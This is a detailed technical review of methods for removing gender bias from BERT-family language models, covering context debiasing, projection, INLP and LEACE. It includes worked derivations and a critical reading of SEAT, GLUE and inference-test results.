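Kaneko and Bollegala chose the remaining hyperparameters, the values fixed before training, using the development data of SEAT-6, the career and family test. They tried values of α and β between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and used the same search to set the learning rate, which scales each update, to 0.00005 and the batch size to 32 sentences. They ran the experiments on one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

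The weight β = 0.8 was tuned on SEAT-6, so a low score on that test after debiasing is weaker evidence than a low score on SEAT-7 or SEAT-8. SEAT-6 also measures bias and not what the model can still do, so the tuning did not select for the weight that best preserves meaning.

### How much gender do these weights remove?

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, a reader might guess that the method removes a fifth of the gender in a profession word. In one idealised case that is exactly right. The calculation is our own and does not appear in the paper. It assumes that there is one gender direction g of length one, that the embedding can move freely, and that both terms of the loss act on it. If e₀ is the original embedding, training looks for the e that minimises

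α(g·e)² + β‖e − e₀‖²

At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

2α(g·e)g + 2β(e − e₀) = 0

The first part points along g, so e and e₀ can differ only along g, and the rest of the embedding stays as it was. Taking the inner product with g and solving for g·e gives

g·e = β/(α + β) × (g·e₀)

Training thus removes a fraction α/(α + β) of the gender component, or 20% with the published weights. For the embedding (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) used earlier to illustrate hard projection, the gender component falls from 2 to 1.6 and the embedding becomes (1.76, 0.68). Its cosine with the gender direction falls only from 0.89 to 0.85, whereas hard projection reduces it to zero.

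The real method can remove much more, because the published regulariser covers attribute sentences but not profession sentences, so it doesn't directly limit changes to "nurse" in a sentence without an attribute word. Suppose a model has only two parameters, p and q, both starting at 1. The gender component of "she" in an attribute sentence is p, and that of "nurse" in a profession sentence is p + q. The penalty is then (p + q)² and the regulariser is (p − 1)². Leaving p at 1 and setting q to −1 makes both terms zero, so "nurse" loses its whole gender component while that of "she" is unchanged, however small α is.

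BERT has far more parameters than this, which allows more such solutions. But it also has to reproduce the original embeddings of every word in more than 50,000 attribute sentences, some of which mention professions. If the parameters that make "nurse" feminine also strongly affect the embeddings in those sentences, the regulariser could even keep the reduction below 20%.

The size and number of the attribute vectors also affect how much training removes. If they all lie along g and their squared lengths add up to s, the share removed from a free embedding is αs/(αs + β). One vector of length one gives 20% again, one vector of length two gives 50%, and 446 vectors of length one give 99%. It is therefore hard to judge the strength of debiasing from the weights 0.2 and 0.8 without knowing the scale of the two terms.

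### What "he" and "she" have in common

The idealised case used a gender direction, but the published penalty uses the attribute vectors themselves, so it also punishes what they share. A second example, also our own, shows by how much. Let the first coordinate stand for gender, the second for whatever "he" and "she" share, such as being pronouns for people, and the third for everything else:

he = (1, 2, 0), she = (−1, 2, 0), nurse = (−0.5, 1.5, 1)

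"Nurse" has a larger inner product with "she" (3.5) than with "he" (2.5), and the published penalty is 2.5² + 3.5² = 18.5. Subtracting the component along the difference between "he" and "she" turns "nurse" into (0, 1.5, 1), which has an inner product of 3 with each pronoun. This removes the bias towards "she", but the penalty only falls to 3² + 3² = 18, a drop of less than 3%.

To see where the other 97% comes from, write c for the midpoint of the two pronouns, here (0, 2, 0), and d for half their difference, here (1, 0, 0). Then "he" is c + d, "she" is c − d, and for any embedding e

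(he·e)² + (she·e)² = 2(c·e)² + 2(d·e)²

For "nurse", the part with d is 0.5 and measures the stereotype. The part with c is 18 and would be just as large if "nurse" had no gender component.

Because of this imbalance, a small gradient descent step reduces the shared component of "nurse" by four times as large a percentage as the gender component. The table shows where "nurse" ends up if the regulariser acts on it directly, with the published weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The difference penalty in the third row is the squared inner product of "nurse" with the vector "he" minus "she", which is (2, 0, 0). The last column is the cosine with "she" minus the cosine with "he", the kind of quantity SEAT measures.

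| Treatment | "Nurse" | Published penalty | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 1.5, 1) | 18.5 | 0.24 |
| Published penalty | (−0.33, 0.5, 1) | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Difference penalty | (−0.25, 1.5, 1) | 18.1 | 0.12 |
| Full removal of the difference | (0, 1.5, 1) | 18.0 | 0 |

Training on the published penalty reduces that penalty by 88% and shrinks the gender component by a third. But it also shrinks the shared component by two thirds, so gender makes up a larger part of what remains, and the cosine gap rises slightly. Training on the difference penalty halves the gap and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged. A larger α would eventually reduce the gap under the published penalty too. At α = β = 0.5, the gap falls to 0.15, but "nurse" loses eight ninths of its shared component.

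These numbers depend on the invented vectors. A real model has hundreds of attribute words, and its regulariser acts only indirectly on most profession sentences. The example shows that a falling loss is poor evidence of falling bias, but not that context debiasing fails in BERT. The problem is probably worse in strongly anisotropic layers, because the published penalty counts the shared part once for each attribute word.

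Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ADEPT*, raise much the same objection after running context debiasing on BERT-large, arguing that it completely removes the meaning of attribute words from neutral words. They averaged each word's last-layer embedding over 30 sentences and plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. After context debiasing, gendered and neutral words formed separate groups, and the distance between the two words of a gendered pair was negligible compared with the distance between the groups.

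In the worked example too, "nurse" moves away from both pronouns, and its cosine with each falls by just over 0.3. The map alone would be weak evidence, because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups and Yang and colleagues were presenting a rival method. The penalty in their method compares how far the feminine and masculine averages are from the same neutral words, so what the two averages share matters much less.

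### Penalties on the difference

Several earlier methods did use the difference between masculine and feminine words in their penalty. Zhao and colleagues trained static embeddings from scratch with one coordinate reserved for gender. In the remaining coordinates, they penalised the squared inner product between neutral words and the average of this difference. In 2019, Kaneko and Bollegala used the same kind of penalty to debias finished static embeddings. They added a term for reconstructing the original vectors of the whole vocabulary, which also protected the profession words. Context debiasing no longer uses the difference direction or directly protects profession words.

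Kaneko and Bollegala do not discuss the change, but the new penalty follows from their stated goal that a profession embedding contain no information about any attribute word. This goal is stricter than treating "he" and "she" alike. One advantage is that it needs no word pairs. Another is that an embedding orthogonal to every attribute vector is also orthogonal to every gender direction built by adding and subtracting those vectors, including the difference of means and the components that PCA finds in pair differences, so it would not matter which estimator a later test used.

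This could be useful if gender occupies more than one direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch BERT model, concludes that gender is spread over many embedding dimensions, not stored in a single "gender unit". There could still be a single gender direction, because one direction can have non-zero entries in all 768 coordinates. But if there are several gender directions, penalising one average difference will miss some of them.

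In BERT-base, 446 attribute vectors could span 446 of the 768 dimensions, so making a profession word orthogonal to all of them might leave it only 322. A compromise would be to subtract the midpoint between the feminine and masculine averages from each attribute vector before computing the penalty. In the example with "he", "she" and "nurse", this reduces the published penalty to 0.5, the part that measures the stereotype. With longer lists, the penalty would still cover several directions, and it would also remove from profession words whatever else distinguishes one attribute word from another, such as the family meaning of "mother" and "father".

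A penalty on the difference can also go wrong. In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, Bordia and Bowman (2019) trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, with a penalty on the projection of neutral words onto a gender subspace. They built the subspace from the differences within word pairs, keeping enough directions to capture half of the variation. To measure bias, they generated text with the model and compared how often each word occurred within ten words of feminine and of masculine words.

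For a model trained on news articles, the average bias fell from 0.51 without a penalty to 0.34 with a penalty weight of 0.5. At a weight of 1.0 it rose to 0.62, higher than with no penalty. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 118.0 to 116.2 and then rose to 120.6. Bordia and Bowman conclude that the model becomes unstable when the weight exceeds an optimum. Their model learned its embeddings from scratch, so the best weight for BERT may be quite different, but the result suggests that a larger α won't necessarily remove more bias.

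### Inner product or cosine?

Context debiasing penalises inner products, whereas SEAT measures cosines. An inner product depends on length as well as angle, so either turning a vector or shortening it can reduce the penalty. Turning "nurse" away from the attribute vectors changes its cosines. Halving its length, from (−0.5, 1.5, 1) to (−0.25, 0.75, 0.5), cuts the published penalty from 18.5 to 4.6 without changing any cosine, so SEAT would show no improvement. Length also affects how much each attribute word contributes to the penalty. If the averaged vector of "she" were twice as long as that of "he" and at the same angle to "nurse", it would contribute four times as much.

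BERT's architecture limits how far fine-tuning can take the shortcut of shrinking the embedding. Each layer ends by standardising every token's vector to the same mean and variance, then applies a scale and an offset that all tokens share. Reducing the shared scale would also shrink the embeddings of words in attribute sentences, which the regulariser would penalise.

Replacing the inner product with the cosine would rule out the shortcut, but what "he" and "she" share would still be a problem. For the original "nurse", the squared cosines with the two pronouns add up to 1.06. Fully removing the he-she difference from "nurse" raises the sum to 1.11, because the vector gets shorter and the shared component makes up more of it. A penalty on cosines with the attribute vectors would therefore rise when the stereotype disappeared.

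## What did the method do to BERT, RoBERTa and three other models?

Context debiasing lowered most of the SEAT scores in Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 experiments. In two of the five models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, it also made performance on ordinary language tasks much worse. The other three models were BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. ALBERT is a small relative of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer. DistilBERT has 6 layers, while the others have 12. ELECTRA was pre-trained to spot replaced words.

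The researchers debiased each model, ran SEAT on its final layer and fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. The table compares each original model with the version they recommend, which applies the penalty to profession words at all layers. A dagger marks effects significant at the 0.01 level.

| Model | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04† → 0.68† | 0.18 → −0.09 | 0.81† → 0.60† | 75.8 → 74.9 |
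| RoBERTa | 1.21† → 0.51† | 1.34† → 0.15 | 1.01† → 0.02 | 80.6 → 68.7 |
| ALBERT | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.48† → 0.02 | 1.12† → 0.18 | 79.2 → 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26† → 0.70† | 0.31 → −0.83 | 0.74† → −0.66 | 70.9 → 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.46† → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.15 | 72.0 → 73.6 |

Ten of the 15 effects were significant before debiasing and four afterwards. RoBERTa's scores fell the most. BERT's changed less, and its effects on SEAT-6 and SEAT-8 stayed significant. ELECTRA's SEAT-6 effect doubled, but it wasn't significant before or after debiasing, so the rise could be noise.

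In DistilBERT, two effects changed sign. After debiasing, the model associated mathematics and science with women more strongly than it did the arts, and on SEAT-7 this reversed association was larger than the original one. Neither reversed effect has a dagger, because the permutation test checks only for associations in the stereotyped direction. The fall from ten significant effects to four therefore includes DistilBERT's SEAT-8 effect, which became an opposite effect of nearly the same size.

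### Noise in the SEAT scores

BERT's fall from 1.04 to 0.68 on SEAT-6 is hard to interpret, because Kaneko and Bollegala give one result per setting and no spread over random seeds. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports three runs of a different debiasing method on BERT-base, with standard deviations of 0.31 on SEAT-6, 0.49 on SEAT-7 and 0.29 on SEAT-8. If context debiasing varies as much, BERT's improvement on SEAT-6 is no larger than the typical difference between two runs.

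RoBERTa's scores fell by 0.70, 1.19 and 0.99, each more than twice the corresponding standard deviation, so these falls are harder to attribute to chance. The last two are more convincing than the first, which was on SEAT-6, the test Kaneko and Bollegala used to tune the method.

Even the unmodified models' scores depend on the implementation. For BERT-base, the SEAT-6 effect is 1.04 in Kaneko and Bollegala's paper, 0.93 in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) and 0.48 in *MABEL*. For RoBERTa, it is 1.21 in Kaneko and Bollegala's paper and 0.92 in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021). The choice of sentence vector may be one cause. *MABEL*, for example, passes BERT's output through an extra layer before comparing sentences. Before-and-after comparisons within one paper are still meaningful, but a score of 0.5 in one paper may correspond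 to 1.0 in another.

Some researchers no longer rely on SEAT. He et al. left it out of their main evaluation, citing its high variance and counter-intuitive results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT, partly because its results become erratic when the templates contain more context.

### The damage to RoBERTa and ALBERT

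RoBERTa's GLUE average fell by almost 12 points. Its score dropped from 93.8 to 78.1 on SST-2 (film reviews), from 91.2 to 81.6 on MRPC (paraphrases) and from 89.8 to 73.7 on STS-B (sentence similarity). On RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another), it dropped from 71.8 to 53.8, little better than guessing. ALBERT's losses were similar, with RTE falling from 70.0 to 54.9.

Including the fifth task, WNLI, in the average makes the damage look smaller. RoBERTa scored exactly 56.3 on WNLI in seven of the eight versions that Kaneko and Bollegala tested, including the original, as we would expect if the model had learned to give every item the same answer. On the other four tasks, RoBERTa's average falls from 86.7 to 71.8 after debiasing.

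WNLI is also the reason DistilBERT and ELECTRA appear to improve. On the other four tasks, DistilBERT's average fell from 79.2 to 78.8, ELECTRA's from 78.3 to 77.5, and BERT's from 80.6 to 80.2. These drops of less than a point are within the noise for such small tasks. RTE, for example, has 277 development examples, so a score of 60 on it has a standard error of about three points.

A loss of 12 points is too large to be sampling noise. The loss also hardly depended on where the penalty was applied. Across the six settings, RoBERTa's average ranged from 66.6 to 69.3 and ALBERT's from 66.3 to 68.2. Even with a penalty on the first layer alone, RoBERTa scored 68.8. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose pre-trained information during debiasing. They left a remedy to future research.

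### Training on random word lists

A control experiment supports their suspicion. Kaneko and Bollegala pooled the attribute words and profession words, drew two new lists at random from the pool and ran the same all-layer, token-level training. If the method works because it separates professions from gender, training on these mixed lists should have less effect.

| Model, random lists | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | GLUE average |
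|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.16† | −0.08 | −0.29 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.39† | 0.40† | 0.39† | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.41† | 0.34 | 1.08† | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 1.35† | 0.66† | −0.25 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.43† | 0.49† | −0.22 | 72.6 |

With random lists as a control, RoBERTa's GLUE average fell to 66.5, slightly lower than the 68.7 it reached with the proper lists. Most of that difference comes from WNLI. ALBERT's average fell to 66.7 with random lists. If removing gender from profession words caused the loss, the control should have lowered the scores much less. The training procedure is a more likely cause. For example, the learning rate may be too high for these models, or the penalty may distort the embeddings whichever words it covers. The experiment can't separate these causes because the control uses the same learning rate and penalty.

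The control's SEAT results are mixed. The control raised the SEAT-6 score in all five models, whereas the proper lists lowered it in four. The control also left the number of significant effects at ten. Both results suggest that the choice of words matters.

Effect sizes on the other two tests, SEAT-7 and SEAT-8, are less favourable to the method. Averaged over both tests and all five models, ignoring signs, the effect was 0.65 originally, 0.42 with random lists and 0.28 with the proper lists, so the random lists achieved about 60% of the reduction. Kaneko and Bollegala write that random lists debias BERT to some extent but are not effective on the other models. RoBERTa's results don't fit that description, since random lists reduced its effect from 1.34 to 0.40 on SEAT-7 and from 1.01 to 0.39 on SEAT-8, although both effects remained significant.

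It is also unclear how much gender the control removes. The pool contains 446 gendered words and 166 professions, so nearly three quarters of the words on a random list are gendered. In about a fifth of the resulting word pairs, a profession still has to become orthogonal to a gendered word, as in the real method. Other pairs push "she" away from "uncle", or one profession away from another. The control may therefore lower SEAT scores because it removes some gender, because the penalty shrinks the large component that all embeddings share, or both. The shrinking would happen with any words, so a control with unrelated words, such as "table" and "river", would help to tell these explanations apart.

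### Which words and layers to penalise

The evidence for the recommended setting, token-level debiasing of all layers, is stronger than the evidence for the method as a whole. With that setting, four SEAT effects across the five models remained significant, compared with eight to ten for each of the other five settings. In 13 of the 30 debiased models, SEAT-6 was higher than in the original. The worst result for BERT came from sentence-level debiasing of the last layer, which raised SEAT-6 from 1.04 to 1.51 and SEAT-8 from 0.81 to 1.52. Kaneko and Bollegala chose the best setting from the same results they report, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated, but a gap between four and eight is substantial.

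Later papers do not always compare their methods with the recommended version. *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) lists effects of 1.13, 0.34 and 0.12 for context debiasing of BERT, which are the 2021 results for sentence-level debiasing of all layers. Its figures for ALBERT and DistilBERT also match the sentence-level version. The effects in its comparison average 0.53 for BERT, 0.33 for ALBERT and 1.11 for DistilBERT, while the recommended version would have averaged 0.46, 0.12 and 0.73.

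The main results cover only the final layer, so Kaneko and Bollegala also ran SEAT on every layer and averaged the scores. They did this for token-level debiasing of all layers, only the last layer, and only the first layer.

| Model | Test | All layers debiased | Only the last | Only the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SEAT-6 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | SEAT-7 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| | SEAT-8 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
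| RoBERTa | SEAT-6 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| | SEAT-7 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| | SEAT-8 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Across the five models, debiasing every layer gave the smallest average in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on SEAT-6. The differences are often tiny, as with BERT on SEAT-8. They are larger for ALBERT, where the SEAT-6 average was 0.46 after debiasing all layers and 1.15 after debiasing only the last.

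After debiasing, RoBERTa's SEAT-8 effect was only 0.02 in the final layer but averaged 0.61 across all layers, so much of the association remained in the lower layers. Kaneko and Bollegala give no layer averages for the original models, so we can't tell how much debiasing reduced them. The averages also use signed effects, so a positive effect in one layer can cancel a negative one in another.

### Under-debiased and over-debiased models

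Kaneko and Bollegala also plotted each profession word by its similarity to feminine and masculine words. For the feminine score, they averaged the word's embeddings over sentences, took the cosine with the feminine vectors and averaged over layers. They then divided the result by the same quantity for feminine words. The masculine score works the same way. They interpret a score of zero to mean that a profession word contains no information about that gender, and a score of one to mean that it contains all of it.

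Before debiasing, most profession words scored close to one. In BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, debiasing moved the words as a group towards zero while roughly keeping the shape of their distribution. In RoBERTa, the words ended up spread between zero and about one, which Kaneko and Bollegala call under-debiasing. In ALBERT, they clustered around zero, which Kaneko and Bollegala call over-debiasing. They conclude that neither RoBERTa nor ALBERT kept the structure of its original embeddings, and connect this with the poor GLUE scores.

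The scores are a poor measure of gender, however, because they include the component that all embeddings share. In the earlier three-dimensional example of a narrow cone, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.98 with "she" and 0.97 with "he". It would therefore seem to contain nearly all the information about both genders, although its stereotype is only the difference of 0.01. A word that moves towards zero on both axes may have lost mainly the shared component. Its distance from the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, would be a better measure of gender.

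The plot shows that debiasing changed RoBERTa's and ALBERT's embeddings very differently. Both models lost about 12 points on GLUE, so the amount of gender removed from profession words is unlikely to explain the loss.

### The inference test

Kaneko and Bollegala measured bias in a task using the inference test designed by Dev and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and then gave it template pairs such as "The nurse ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel". The correct answer is always "neutral", but a model that relies on the stereotype tends to predict "entailment".

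Three scores summarise the answers. Net Neutral is the average probability of "neutral". Fraction Neutral is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable answer. The threshold score, T:0.7, is the share of pairs for which the probability of "neutral" is at least 0.7. For example, if the probability of "neutral" is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for three pairs, and the probability of entailment is 0.5 for the third, then Net Neutral is 63%, Fraction Neutral is 67% and T:0.7 is 33%.

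| Version of BERT | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 |
| Random lists | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 |
| Context debiasing | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 |
| Projection by Dev and colleagues | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed between 80.5 and 81.2 for every version, so none of them was always answering "neutral", which would have scored 100 on all three measures. Context debiasing beat the projection method on two of the three scores, but Dev and colleagues had used BERT-large, so the models compared differed in size as well as method.

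Context debiasing improved BERT's scores mostly by raising the probability it gave to the correct answer, "neutral". The original BERT already chose that answer for 96.4% of the pairs, and debiasing added only 0.4 points. Net Neutral, which depends on the probability, rose by 5.5 points. Debiasing with random word lists produced 3.5 of those 5.5 points, and 3.8 of the 6.1 points gained on T:0.7. So roughly 60% of the gain doesn't depend on sorting the words into gendered words and professions, about the same share as on SEAT-7 and SEAT-8.

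He and colleagues repeated the test with the debiased BERT that Kaneko and Bollegala had released, fine-tuning it on SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. Over three runs, Net Neutral averaged 79.9 for the original model and 85.8 for the debiased one, with a standard deviation of about 3 points for each. The improvement was about as large as in 2021. But the 2021 difference between the proper and the random lists, 2.0 points, is smaller than the variation between runs. Fraction Neutral rose from 87.9 to 90.6, an increase also smaller than its standard deviation of about 5 points.

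He and colleagues froze the debiased model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. It scored 24.0 on Net Neutral and 7.8 on Fraction Neutral, compared with 40.9 and 51.2 for the original BERT, which they quote from Dev and colleagues. Debiasing may not have increased the bias, because the test counts every answer other than "neutral" as biased, and a model whose frozen embeddings are less useful for inference will also do badly. The two sets of results also come from different research groups.

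### Later tests of the same method

Three later papers tested context debiasing on RoBERTa, and all found some reduction in bias on tests of the model's predictions. Kaneko and colleagues applied it to the base and large versions in 2022. They report lower bias on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a measure of their own, but give the results for individual models only as charts.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) report that RoBERTa-base's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 55.0 to 51.5, where 50 is ideal. Its combined StereoSet score rose from 66.5 to 69.2, and a gender neutrality score from their DiFair benchmark rose from 73.4 to 80.3, where 100 is ideal for both. They describe the method as a linear projection, not as fine-tuning with a penalty, so it is uncertain how closely their version follows the original.

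Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, corrected faulty items in the gender parts of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet before testing. With the method, RoBERTa's score fell from 60.3 to 56.5 on the corrected CrowS-Pairs and from 69.2 to 68.5 on the corrected StereoSet. They then reweighted the items so that personality traits, beliefs, behaviour and physical characteristics counted equally. With this weighting, the score fell by 9.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and rose by 0.4 on StereoSet. Each benchmark has around 200 items, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Only the reweighted CrowS-Pairs result looks like a clear improvement, and the StereoSet results don't confirm it.

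None of the three papers gives GLUE scores for the debiased RoBERTa, so they neither confirm nor refute the 12-point loss. StereoSet's combined score offers a weak check because it cannot exceed the language modelling score. The debiased RoBERTa's combined score of 69.2 therefore means that it preferred a meaningful option to a meaningless one in at least 69% of items. The model was not simply guessing, but it could still have become noticeably worse.

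Later tests by He and colleagues found larger losses for BERT than the 2021 paper did. BERT's average over eight GLUE tasks fell from 81.8 to 79.4, mostly because of drops on two small tasks, RTE (65.0 to 57.0) and MRPC (85.3 to 77.5 in accuracy). The method also did not reduce bias on CrowS-Pairs, where the score went from 57.3 to 58.0.

Yang and colleagues ran context debiasing on BERT-large with the original hyperparameters. RTE fell from 69.3 to 61.0 and MRPC from 83.1 to 70.3, while SST-2 stayed at 92.8. SEAT-6 rose from 0.37 to 0.94, and SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 ended at −0.81 and −0.94. StereoSet's language modelling score fell only from 86.3 to 84.4 on items about gender, but from 84.2 to 58.0 over all topics. This fits the regulariser's design, which protects embeddings only in sentences that contain a gendered word. The results also suggest that hyperparameters tuned on BERT-base can damage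 a larger model in the same family.

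## Can gender be projected out without retraining the model?

Context debiasing can damage a model because it changes parameters that every word shares. Projection methods transform the embeddings instead, without changing the parameters. Users of these methods have to choose which layers to transform and how much gender information to remove.

### Projecting at BERT's input

BERT's starting vectors are static, so hard projection works on them as it does on word2vec. In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev and colleagues took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" and projected that direction out of all the starting vectors.

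They fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI and ran their inference test, on which an unbiased model would score 100. They also projected out random directions as a control.

| Direction removed | When | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.1 | 39.7 | 20.9 |
| Gender | testing only | 39.6 | 37.1 | 16.7 |
| Random | testing only | 39.8 | 38.8 | 20.1 |
| Gender | fine-tuning and testing | 51.6 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
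| Random | fine-tuning and testing | 33.8 | 29.6 | 16.8 |

The projection itself requires no training, but in this experiment it helped only when it was also applied during fine-tuning. Projecting only at test time made all three scores slightly worse, probably because fine-tuning had adapted the layers to inputs with a gender component and removing it afterwards disrupted them. When the projection was in place during fine-tuning as well, the scores rose and accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at 90.2%.

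Removing a random direction during fine-tuning lowered Net Neutral by 8 points, nearly as much as removing gender raised it, though Dev and colleagues call the effect of random directions negligible. One direction out of 768 should matter very little, so the scores may vary a lot between fine-tuning runs. The results for ELMo are steadier. Projecting gender out of its static first layer raised Fraction Neutral from 39.1 to 50.2, while projecting out random directions changed it by about one point.

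Projection also makes the vectors of "she" and "he" identical, because they differ by exactly a multiple of the direction removed. BERT then receives the same input for "The nurse said he was tired" and "The nurse said she was tired". The inference test does not measure this problem because it uses pairs such as "man" and "woman", which remain distinguishable since their difference is not exactly parallel to that direction. *OSCaR* (2020) raises a related objection, that projection also weakens legitimate associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "mother".

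### Projecting in the upper layers

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied projections near the top of BERT. They started with the final sentence vector and worked backwards, keeping the existing projections as they added each new one. They next projected the sentence vector from layer 12, then every token's hidden state from layer 11. They applied the last projection inside layer 11's attention mechanism, which mixes information between tokens.

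They found the directions by running PCA on the differences between hidden states for paired sentences that differ only in gender. Some versions removed two directions from a hidden state instead of one. They also tried a weighted projection, which replaces a hidden state h with h − v(h·g)g, where v is the share of variance that the direction g explains. If v is 0.6, this removes 60% of the component along g. The combinations gave 74 debiased models.

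Dawkins and colleagues first test the model with next-sentence prediction, a task from BERT's pre-training in which the model judges whether one sentence plausibly follows another. They took the items from StereoSet and deleted those that weren't about gender. As a control, they added a gender-swapped copy of each item, because one follow-up may score higher simply for being shorter.

One item begins "My mother was wearing a polka dot dress". BERT assigned a probability of 0.999 to a follow-up about baking and 0.025 to one about going back to school, a difference of 0.973. In the swapped version, about a father in polka dot pants, the probabilities were 0.993 and 0.989, a difference of 0.004. The bias score is the first difference minus the second, or 0.969. Dawkins and colleagues average this score over the most biased 10% of items and call the result Strength.

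A second measure, Distance, is based on how much the probability BERT assigns to an unrelated follow-up sentence changes with gender. After a sentence about gentlemen gathering for a men's retreat, BERT assigned a probability of 0.015 to a remark about tomorrow's weather. The probability rose to 0.999 when the first sentence was about ladies and a women's retreat instead. Distance averages these gaps, again over the largest 10%.

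For the downstream test, they applied the projections to BERT fine-tuned for natural language inference and used 10,824 of the occupation pairs designed by Dev and colleagues. Their fairness score multiplies accuracy by parity, the share of occupations for which the prediction is the same for both genders. Both measures are needed because accuracy doesn't show whether errors differ by gender, and a model can have high parity while being equally wrong about men and women, as with one model that had a parity of 88% and an accuracy of 11%.

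The table gives the best result at each stage. The Strength and Distance figures can come from different models, but each fairness score comes from the same model as the SNLI accuracy beside it.

| Earliest projection | Strength (ideal 0) | Distance (ideal 0) | Fairness (ideal 1) | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence vector | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 84.6% |
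| Layer 12 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 86.8% |
| Layer 11 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 83.7% |
| Attention in layer 11 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 85.0% |

Projecting only the final sentence vector did not improve Strength. Projecting individual tokens in layer 11 produced the large gain in fairness, raising parity from 10% to 81% and accuracy on the occupation pairs from 38% to 80%. The model with the best fairness score lost 5.2 points of SNLI accuracy, slightly more than the 5% limit that Dawkins and colleagues set. Their summary also gives 0.41 for the attention stage, but their full results include the model with 0.53 shown here. If the limit were applied strictly, the 0.53 model would be the best of all 74.

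The limit helps rule out models that simply answer "neutral" too often. The highest fairness score, 0.92, came from a model whose SNLI accuracy had fallen to 70%. Weighting the projection of the final sentence vector helped prevent such losses, raising average SNLI accuracy from 75.6% to 81.4% across 37 pairs of models that differed only in this weighting.

Strength and fairness were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04 across 76 models, so a developer who chose a projection by its StereoSet result would have learned almost nothing about bias in the inference task. The model with the lowest Strength had a fairness score of only 0.38 and an SNLI accuracy of 66%.

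### Removing one direction after another

These projections remove only one or two directions chosen in advance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, instead let classifiers find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses.
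3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and continue until none does better than guessing.

The result is a single matrix that combines all the projections and can be applied to new embeddings.

A small example of our own shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose the feminine embeddings are (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the masculine ones are (−1, −2) and (−1, 0). An SVM separates them by the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves feminine values of 2 and 0 and masculine values of −2 and 0, so a second classifier can still get three of the four right. INLP then removes the second coordinate too, which reduces every embedding to zero.

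Real embeddings can lose more dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on static GloVe embeddings, using words they had labelled by their position between "he" and "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling feminine-leaning from masculine-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the differences within ten hand-picked word pairs, such as "she" and "he", left it at 80.7%.

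The BERT experiment used online biographies and predicted each person's profession from the final-layer vector for the whole text. It removed the directions that 300 classifiers used to predict gender, up to 300 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and retrained only the profession classifier. The measure of bias was the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's professions and how often it correctly identified women's. The typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

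That many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the group means protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes other words' nearest neighbours less, though INLP got better WEAT scores. In the small example, the group means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Projecting out the direction between them moves both groups to the same two points, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so one step removes gender and leaves one dimension.

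### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean embedding. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the groups share a mean, the classifier can do no better than always giving its output at that mean.

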